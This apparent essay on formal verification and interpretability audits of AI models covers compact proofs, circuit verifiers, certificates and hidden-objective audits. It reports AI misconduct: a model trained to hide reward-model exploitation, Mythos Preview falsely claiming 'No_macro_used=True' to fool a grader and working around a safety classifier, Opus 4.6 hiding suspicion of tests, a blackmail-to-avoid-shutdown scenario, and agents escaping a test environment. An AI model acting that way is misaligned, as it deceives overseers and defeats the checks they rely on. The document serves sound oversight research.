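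V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of θ, for every θ and every E

A complete proof consists of a mathematical argument that this inequality always holds and a record of running V on the weights in question. The argument covers every model with the same architecture, so people have to check it only once.

The explanation determines which inputs V groups together and which parts of the weights it approximates. For everything the explanation leaves out, V uses the values that would hurt accuracy most. If the explanation is poor, these worst-case values lower the bound, perhaps to zero, which is useless because every model's accuracy is at least zero. The alternative is to check more cases, which takes more computation. Either way, a wrong explanation can't produce a false bound, just as a buggy search procedure in LCF can't produce a false theorem.

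### Finding the largest of four numbers

The models in the main experiment read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different seeds, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. Proving this by running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

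The models use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number dominates. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

A much shorter proof relies on how a model of this design combines its inputs. For the input (12, 50, 31, 20), the right answer is 50. Each of the four numbers contributes to a given wrong answer's lead over the right one, and the model avoids that wrong answer if the total is negative. If 50 contributes −10, 20 contributes −1, 12 contributes 2 and 31 contributes 3, the total is −6. Replacing the 12 with a second 31 would make the total −5, and replacing the 31 with a second 12 would make it −7. The original total has to lie between these two, so if the model avoids the wrong answer on both of these simpler inputs, it also avoids it on the original.

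The program therefore needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the model writes its answer from that position. There are fewer than 90,000 combinations of these three values. For each combination, the program assumes the least favourable order, and it counts an input as wrong unless every simpler input related to it passes. This proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31% and takes about 2²⁵ operations. Running every input would take four million times as many.

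Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. Attention drops quickly as numbers get smaller, so numbers well below the largest have little influence, and the program can group them and check one worst case for the whole group. This reduces the computation to about 2²¹ operations but lowers the bound to 70.2%.

Even that bound depends on a trick for handling quantities that vary together; without it, the bound was only 34.9%. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 when the last number is 5, and 0 and 10 when it is 6. The lead is always 10. But a program that saves time by finding the smallest value of each part separately gets a lead of 0, which no input produces. The trick moves the second part's average for each last number into the first part before the program looks for the smallest values.

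| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Some other proofs replace the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which the attention a number receives depends only on its size. Models that fitted the pattern better tended to have higher bounds, although in the clearest case the fit explained only 41% of the variation. This suggests that a bound can also be used to score an explanation, and fluent wording can't raise that score.

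### Choosing between rival explanations

A score of this kind is useful when explanations conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same small network. It had learned a group operation, such as finding the combined effect of two rearrangements of five objects.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new explanation of how these networks work and uses compact proofs to compare it with an older one. The verifier computes how far the right answer leads in a simplified version of the network, and then how much the real network's scores can differ from the simplified ones. It counts an input as proved correct if the lead is larger than that difference. On one example network, the proof based on the new explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of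 100%, and the proof based on the older one gave 0%. The 0% bound doesn't show that the older explanation is false, since a better proof based on it might give a higher bound.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* reports that its proofs ran three times faster than checking every pair, and that 45% of the trained networks got an accuracy bound of at least 95%. The savings were modest even though the task was small, since five objects have only 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 pairs to check.

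MLPs have been another difficulty. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier studies of networks that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) treated the MLP as a black box or listed its outputs for every input. Listing every output does not reduce the work needed for a proof. The paper gives a shorter description, in which the MLP approximates an integral.

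### Small errors that add up

The simple pattern for attention scores fits very well in the models that find the largest number, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But the scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the small errors could combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

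To see why this happens in a simpler case, suppose 100 errors can each be +0.1 or −0.1. If they are independent, their sum will usually be within 2 of zero. But unless somebody shows that the errors cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, and so for a sum of 10 or −10. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, because nobody knows a pattern that explains why they cancel. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists.

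The problem grows with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of latents. In simplified form, the limit on the error after layer l is

ε(l) ≤ K × ε(l − 1) + e

where K is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input and e is the new error that the layer adds. If K is 3 and e is 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and about 295 after ten.

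The crosscoder method is meant to automate compact proofs, which researchers had previously written by hand for each model and task. It works in principle, but for a small story-writing language model, the bounds were informative only for a single MLP layer, not the whole model. One source of the error was that several latents acted on the same neuron. A training penalty on this overlap raised the strongest latent's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

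Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could also settle for an estimate that is usually right. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on computing such estimates directly from a network's weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), this was substantially more efficient than running the network on random inputs. The networks were wide MLPs with random weights, and it is not yet clear how well the method will work on trained networks. Training might create hidden patterns that make errors add up instead of cancelling.

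### Circuits that match the model over a whole region

Compact proofs bound a model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to try to prove that a circuit, a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour, agrees with the whole network near particular inputs. The verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output.

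The simplest verifiers track the range of every number in the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, a verifier that treats the two terms of x − x separately concludes that the result lies between −1 and 1, when it is always 0. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on each other or divide the region into smaller cases, but they may still fail to prove true claims.

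Hadad and colleagues copied the circuit, connected the copy to the same input as the full network, and asked the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They wanted two guarantees:

- Input robustness: the outputs stay within a chosen distance δ for every input in a small region around the given images, while everything outside the circuit has fixed values.
- Patching robustness: the outputs stay within δ on the given images when everything outside the circuit takes any values that inputs from a whole region could produce.

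The patching guarantee addresses a weakness of ordinary circuit tests, whose results can depend on which replacement values the researcher happens to choose.

They tested image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network for guiding aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). The search starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the circuit still passes. One version tested the circuit on sample inputs, and the other required a proof. These are the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset:

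| Dataset | Size with samples | Size with proof | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were necessarily all robust, because the search kept only changes that the verifier could prove safe. The more informative result is that most sampled circuits were not robust, although the proved ones were only slightly larger. Sampling took less than a second. For patching robustness, circuits from the two usual replacement methods passed 33% to 63% of the time.

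Researchers also prefer small circuits, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose components feed into XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs x₂. Component A computes x₂, B and C both compute x₁, and D computes x₁ XOR x₂. The circuit {A, B, C} gives the right output and fails if any one component is removed, but removing B and C together leaves A, which works alone. The circuit {B, D} also works, and no smaller part of it does, but it is twice the size of {A}.

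The simple search can stop at a circuit like {A, B, C} even though {A} works by itself, because adding a component to a working circuit can break it, as adding B to {A} does. Hadad and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding components can't break a working circuit when circuits have to satisfy both robustness guarantees. The search then always ends at a circuit with no smaller working part. They also calculated a lower limit on the size of a working circuit, and some of the circuits the search found matched it.

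### Guarantees for parts of language models

Several researchers have applied similar methods to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how paraphrases affect sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen culture activated latents related to pathogens. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the strongest latents were about workplace culture, so an auditor who read only the latents would have let the request through.

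In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest latents unchanged. For Gemma 2 2B the figure was about 15. Part of this change comes from the model itself, whose predicted next token changed for 21% of these paraphrases. Stability isn't enough on its own, since a broken autoencoder that always reported the same safe latents would be perfectly stable.

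Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove an upper bound on how far the outputs of GPT-2's autoencoders and transcoders could be from the activations they were meant to reproduce, for any input in a region around each sentence. The bound grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth can't be due only to the verifier overestimating the error. Retraining one autoencoder to account for this check reduced the bound by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee for only 2 or 3 of its 20 strongest latents that they would stay among the strongest.

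*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about which word an attention head attends to most. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Under small changes to the input vectors, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only one. Ordinary inspection would miss this difference. However, the changes were far smaller than the distance to any other word's vector, so the range of inputs covered by each proof included only one actual sentence.

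In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a three-connection circuit, in a model the size of GPT-2, that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each of 1,280 prompts, a solver confirmed that the circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program and keeps that answer under small changes to its final activation. But the circuit differs from the one that training originally produced, because Somani removed the model's normalisation, replaced attention heads with small programs that a person can read, and adjusted the values those programs pass on. In a closely related task with brackets, an exact match required all 144 attention heads, so there was no small circuit to verify.

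### What a verifier adds to the trusted base

An overseer who relies on these guarantees has to trust more than a proof kernel. For the image circuits, the overseer has to trust α,β-CROWN, the large research program that did the verification, along with its numerical libraries and the hardware. The code that joins the circuit to the network also has to be correct, because a mistake there would make the proof about the wrong object. In principle, a verifier could write out a proof of each bound for a small independent program to check, and the overseer would then not have to trust the verifier itself.

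Rounding is another source of risk. Computers round most of the numbers they work with, so a statement about exact numbers may fail for the real program when the margin is very small. Somani proves statements about a version of the circuit that uses exact fractions, then runs the ordinary version on all the prompts to check that the two agree. Gross and colleagues also treat rounding separately from their main arguments.

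Some guarantees rest partly on samples. Zhang and colleagues fully prove their bounds for the first layer. For deeper layers, they estimate the approximation error by sampling and multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2 to be safe. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but an unusual input could still exceed the estimate. Ladner and Althoff used verifiers that can't follow a region of inputs through a whole language model, so they built a separate region at each layer from the activations of known paraphrases. A paraphrase they didn't include might fall outside these regions.

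### What a certificate could be about

Suppose a probe for deception returns 0.73, as the toy probe did earlier. An overseer might want a certificate that the probe ran and gave this score, that the score has some mathematical property, or that the model is being deceptive.

Cryptography can help check that the probe ran as stated. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) explains how to turn a logical statement into arithmetic, with 0 standing for true and any positive number for false. The statement "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. So "3 = 3 and 5 = 4" becomes 0 + 1 = 1, which means false, while "3 = 3 or 5 = 4" becomes 0 × 1 = 0, which means true.

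The prover writes a longer calculation as a table of steps. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover lists 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each later step points to the one it depends on. The prover uses equations to show that every step follows from the one it points to, then uses cryptographic methods to compress these checks into a short proof. A user can verify the proof without repeating the calculation and, if necessary, without seeing the private data.

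The same method could express the multiplications and additions in a probe. A company could then prove that a probe gave a score of 0.73 on its model without publishing the model's weights. If the overseer has the weights, they can simply run the probe again. *BlockCert* (2025) likewise uses recalculation to check extracted pieces of language models. An independent program reloads the files, recalculates the reported measurements and compares hashes, which are short fingerprints used to detect whether a file has changed. Both methods can expose a forged score, but neither can show whether the probe learned to detect punctuation instead of its intended target.

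Mathematical properties of a probe can be easy to prove. The toy probe had weights (1.5, −1, 0.5), and its total before conversion to a probability was 1. The score stays above 0.5 as long as the total stays above 0. If every entry of the activation can change by up to ε, the total can fall by at most ε × (1.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 3ε. The verdict therefore stays the same if each entry changes by less than 1/3, and a person can check this by hand.

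No comparable calculation can establish that the model is being deceptive. The template that Gross and colleagues use works for any score with a formal specification. For the largest-number task, the specification fits on one line. For deception, it would need a rule that takes any transcript and the accompanying activations and decides whether the model was deceptive. A list of labelled transcripts won't do, because it leaves new cases undecided. Two other ways to write the rule have problems of their own:

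- The rule could be the verdict of a trained judge. This is perfectly precise, but the proof would show agreement with the judge, including its mistakes.
- The rule could refer to the model's internals, for example by saying that a model deceives when it asserts something it represents as false. Somebody would then have to define "represents as false" mathematically, probably with a probe or a latent, and whether that instrument reads the model correctly is the original question.

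Both rules could be exact enough for a proof checker, but it is hard to show that either matches what people mean by deception. Better provers and verifiers would not close this specification gap. Accuracy bounds also need a precise description of the inputs. "Four numbers chosen at random" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise description of everything users might type.

### The case for guaranteed safety

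Some researchers think proof should nevertheless be the basis for controlling very capable AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that building systems to satisfy formal requirements is the only way to guarantee control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

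The case for such proofs rests partly on the limits of testing. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that a program is safe only if no input breaks it, so a single exploit disproves its safety, and no finite set of passed tests can prove it when the possible inputs are unlimited. The paper's example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents combined previously unknown vulnerabilities, which more tests of the same kind might not have found.

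By contrast, a single valid proof is enough, and AI systems are getting better at finding proofs. Kang and Kim compare the breach with OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. If AI systems can prove theorems at this rate, the labour of writing safety proofs may soon matter much less than it has.

Scale is the more obvious objection. GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many weights as the largest-number models, and it is tiny by current standards. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect progress to continue. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest getting around this by using AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove the code correct. Somani's rebuilt circuit is a small example of this approach and of one way it can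 fail. Somani installed a readable program in a model with about 8,000 weights. Ordinary retraining then restored good performance, but the model had learned to bypass the program. A proof about the program would then have established little about the model's behaviour. Somani had to restrict the retraining so that it couldn't create a new bypass.

The specification is a harder problem, because a proof that a system causes no harm needs a formal definition of harm and a sufficiently accurate model of the world. An attacker can succeed by exploiting anything the model leaves out, as with the crafted ZIP file used against a verified library. Kang and Kim conclude that a safety proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere rather than eliminating it.

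Proofs are more practical when the requirement concerns an action. Gabbay proposes that AI agents attach certificates to selected actions, such as approving an invoice. A company could require proof that the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is below £10,000. The company wouldn't have to define honesty, and the rule would limit the damage whatever the agent intends. But a dishonest agent could still approve a false invoice for £9,000 from a supplier on the list.

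## Testing instruments and their findings against independent evidence

A certificate for an invoice doesn't show whether the agent that approved it is dishonest. To find that out, overseers have to rely on readings that no proof guarantees. Scientists face a similar problem with any new instrument, so they calibrate it by trying it on things they already know.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described two ways to test what a microscope shows in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). In the first, technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is invisible to the naked eye, and reproduce it in metal. If a microscope shows the same grid and letters, it is working, because the technicians know what they put there. The second compares different microscopes. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence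 microscope, which use such different physical processes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false image.

Interpretability researchers can test an instrument by planting a fact in a model and seeing whether the instrument finds it. They can also check an instrument's findings against independent evidence.

### A small core for a trained instrument

Planted answers could give a trained instrument something close to a checkable core. It would work like this:

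1. The developer freezes the instrument, including its weights, prompt, sampling settings and thresholds, and publishes a hash of the files so that any later change is detectable.
2. A short program runs the target model on a text, copies the activation at an agreed layer and token, and passes it to the instrument.
3. An independent tester secretly prepares target models. Some have a hidden objective that the tester trained into them, and others have none.
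4. A short script compares each reading with the planted answer and counts the misses and false alarms.

A person could read both programs in an afternoon without needing to understand the instrument's weights. The test must include models with no hidden objective, because otherwise an instrument that always reported one would be right every time. The script stays short only if the readings have a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the instrument produces prose, a judge has to decide whether "wants high ratings" matches "exploits errors in the reward model". That judge will probably be a language model, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

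Suppose the instrument finds the planted objective in all 300 models that have one. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. An instrument that missed 1% of cases or more would therefore do this well less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases:

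| Independent cases, no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Results from the same model may not be independent. A tester might train 10 models, each with a different hidden objective, and run 30 prompts on each. If the instrument's success depends mainly on the objective, the 300 results contain little more information than 10 cases. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the instrument's failure rate would then be closer to 26% than to the 1% that 300 independent results would give.

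Keeping the test secret stops a developer from tuning the instrument to it, but doesn't prevent repeated attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an instrument, each with a true miss rate of 1%. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect result is about 63%. The tester therefore has to publish the failed attempts too.

Even a perfect result applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. An objective that a tester deliberately trains into a model may leave much clearer traces than one that emerges by accident during ordinary training, so the 300 cases do not bound the miss rate for accidental ones. A proof kernel gives the right verdict on any proof, including one that an adversary wrote to fool it, whereas this test does not show whether the tool would catch a target model that hides its objective in a way the tester never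 tried.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

The best-known planted case comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Teams of investigators then tried to discover the objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because access to the data could also explain the difference.

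Later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to auditing agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the suspect model's own data, but failed with one trained without the documents about the planted objective. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

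Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their instruments only on generic text. Their target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about the fictitious Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Training had taught the model to act on 47 of them. An audit succeeded if the agent established in its report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

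In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that couldn't search the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of activations across the answer, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help the agents in any set-up. The natural language autoencoder helped agents connect the habits to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

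This is a large relative improvement, though the choice of layer probably helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

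The agents also failed at least 85% of the time, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If 10% of models have a hidden objective like this one, and an audit finds it 15% of the time with no false alarms, then one audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 8.6%.

If repeated audits were independent, ten of them would find the objective at least once about 80% of the time. But the grader in this experiment knew the planted answer, so it could recognise a correct report. In a real audit, people might have ten conflicting reports and would need other evidence to choose between them.

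### Confirming a single finding

Anthropic faced this problem when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes several unexplained behaviours that researchers investigated with a verbalizer and other instruments. (The card calls the verbalizer an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions and did not answer questions.)

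Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. The model replied in Russian to one message from someone who was awake at 3 a.m. drinking vodka. The readings pointed to Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious explanation, appeared. At the word "next", earlier in the same sentence, the verbalizer described the text as opening with Russian, and a latent associated with Russia began to fire. That description of the text was false, since every word was in English, but it was a very good lead on why the model replied in Russian.

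Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up by changing "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the switch and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. Such pairs would teach a model to look for faint signs of a user's native language. They later found training data of this kind.

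This confirmation is strong because it doesn't depend on an instrument. Anyone with access to the data can see that a prompt and its answer are in different languages. The faulty examples existed and are a very likely cause of the switching, but to confirm that, researchers would have to train the model without them and see whether the switching stopped.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result. Latents related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user.

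An attribution graph pointed to a more ordinary cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it wrote its reply, its own answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did. The verbalizer's descriptions supported this account, because they mentioned deception only from the point where the model gave the altered result, not while it was preparing to answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model therefore seems to have noticed the discrepancy after the fact, without having planned to deceive.

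This evidence is weaker than a file of faulty training data. The graph and the verbalizer both depend on networks trained on the target model's activations, so they are less independent of each other than Hacking's two microscopes. A graph can also describe the wrong mechanism. But anyone could test the explanation without an instrument. If the model makes this mistake because it has already worked out the answer, it should report the tool's result on problems too hard for it to solve while reading the question.

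Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested another finding by intervening on the model's activations. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. As in the rabbit couplet experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and shifted the model's activation accordingly at one token of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

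The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the word "odd" more prominent. This supports the interpretation that the model was representing which numbers earned a reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Beliefs that nobody can observe

Developers often test models in simulated scenarios, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and it may not mention its suspicion. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never questioned the scenario. But one description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

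Nobody had planted the belief that the model was being tested, and no training file could confirm that the model held it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the verbalizer reported the belief more often in situations where they expected it to be more common. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A second language model, the grader, flagged the transcript if at least one description suggested that the model thought it was in a test. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand, and their judgements agreed with the grader's 97% of the time.

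Anthropic first compared tests with real use. It reported that the method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions, but less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion of a test. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

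The researchers also calculated how the model's activations differed between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the activations raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

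These results are good evidence that the readings respond to something connected with tests, but weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested. The rewritten prompts look less like exams, so a verbalizer that responded only to the style of exam questions would also mention tests less often. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that mentioned only a task's format, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this distinction hard to draw. Adding the difference between two prompts to the activation may also introduce the idea of a test, which a verbalizer could read whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

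The rates also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts in which there was no suspicion to detect. Sampling 500 tokens would flag about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons. In this respect the method resembles a thermoscope, the forerunner of the thermometer, which showed whether something had become warmer but not its temperature.

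The blackmail test allowed one check of the verbalizer against the model's own words, and the verbalizer did badly. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so more often than the verbalizer's descriptions indicated. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss a short remark. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention the suspicion.

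The UK AI Security Institute found behavioural evidence that Opus 4.6 recognises more tests than it mentions. In the institute's simulations, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when testers asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. These results are consistent with unspoken suspicion but don't prove it, because a model may be able to identify an evaluation when asked without having thought about it beforehand.

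### What readings contribute to release decisions

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide which of its safety standards applied, which depended on whether the model had certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic based its decision on automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks, and testing by outside experts. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Benchmarks could no longer clearly rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey in which none of the 16 employees thought it could.

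The alignment assessment, a separate part of the card, uses interpretability readings to help explain particular behaviours. That assessment also informed the release, so the readings had some influence, but they served more as leads for investigation than as a test the model had to pass.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar division. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, largely because it could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. People can observe this ability directly by giving the model software to attack, so the decision did not require a reading of the model's internals.

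Anthropic made more use of interpretability readings while training Mythos Preview. The company regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded the activity of sparse autoencoder latents associated with concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with a mundane explanation, such as the model reading an article about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

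One flagged transcript exposed a bug in the training environment. The task required the model to delete files, but the environment didn't provide the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a latent labelled as guilt over wrongdoing fired while it considered this plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions. It sometimes fixed problems found this way, but it never trained the model directly on latent activations. That restraint is sensible, because a model trained to keep a latent inactive might learn to behave the same way without activating it.

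This procedure is good for finding leads, but it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves. The threshold for each latent is set so that about one in a hundred reference transcripts would exceed it, even if none contained anything wrong. People also never see the groups that Claude removes, so a mistake at that step could hide a real problem.

Readings also provide supporting evidence of what a model was doing in a particular case. During the training of Mythos Preview, one task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its answer. Anyone reading the code can see that this line is false. The descriptions of the model's activations added a possible motive, to mislead the grader.

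Anthropic considers it "solid evidence" that a concept is present in the activations if the verbalizer consistently mentions it, especially at several tokens. Repeated claims are more likely to be true, but the descriptions come from one verbalizer reading the same text, so a systematic error in the verbalizer could also be repeated. The presence of a concept also doesn't establish what the model believes or intends.

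One case shows how much room for interpretation this leaves. A safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model wrote that the block was right, then produced a version that left a place for the user to add the setting. Latents associated with evasion and secrecy fired, while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents showed the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. This is plausible, but the same latents would have fitted a description of guilt at least as well. The classifier blocked the workaround too, so which interpretation was correct made no difference to safety in this case.

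### How much weight interpretability can bear

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Nanda once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to be confident that an advanced AI system wasn't deceiving people. He now expects it won't be reliable enough for this, but he still thinks it is useful.

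He accepts that tests of behaviour have serious flaws, because a capable deceiver can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but argues that it would be inconsistent to reject those tests for their flaws and then assume that interpretability has none. Current instruments miss features and leave part of each activation unexplained, and researchers have no list of a model's true features to check them against. Models may also contain many messy, specialised rules alongside the tidy structures that instruments find. Even somebody who understood 99% of a model could not be sure that the other 1% was harmless. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular instrument can't read them.

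Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. An instrument that had to meet this standard alone would need to catch about 3,000 independent planted cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it did. The cases would also have to resemble the deception of a system more capable than any that exists today, and nobody knows how to produce such cases. Nanda is less sure about what could happen if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research.

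The case for relying more on interpretability is that behavioural tests have a limit that better tests can't remove. As Seth and Sankarapu argue, a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This problem is also starting to appear in practice. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Opus 4.6, but the model's responses mentioned a suspected test so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Developers also work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly and honest. Its internals may be less shaped to give that impression, as long as developers don't train against the instruments.

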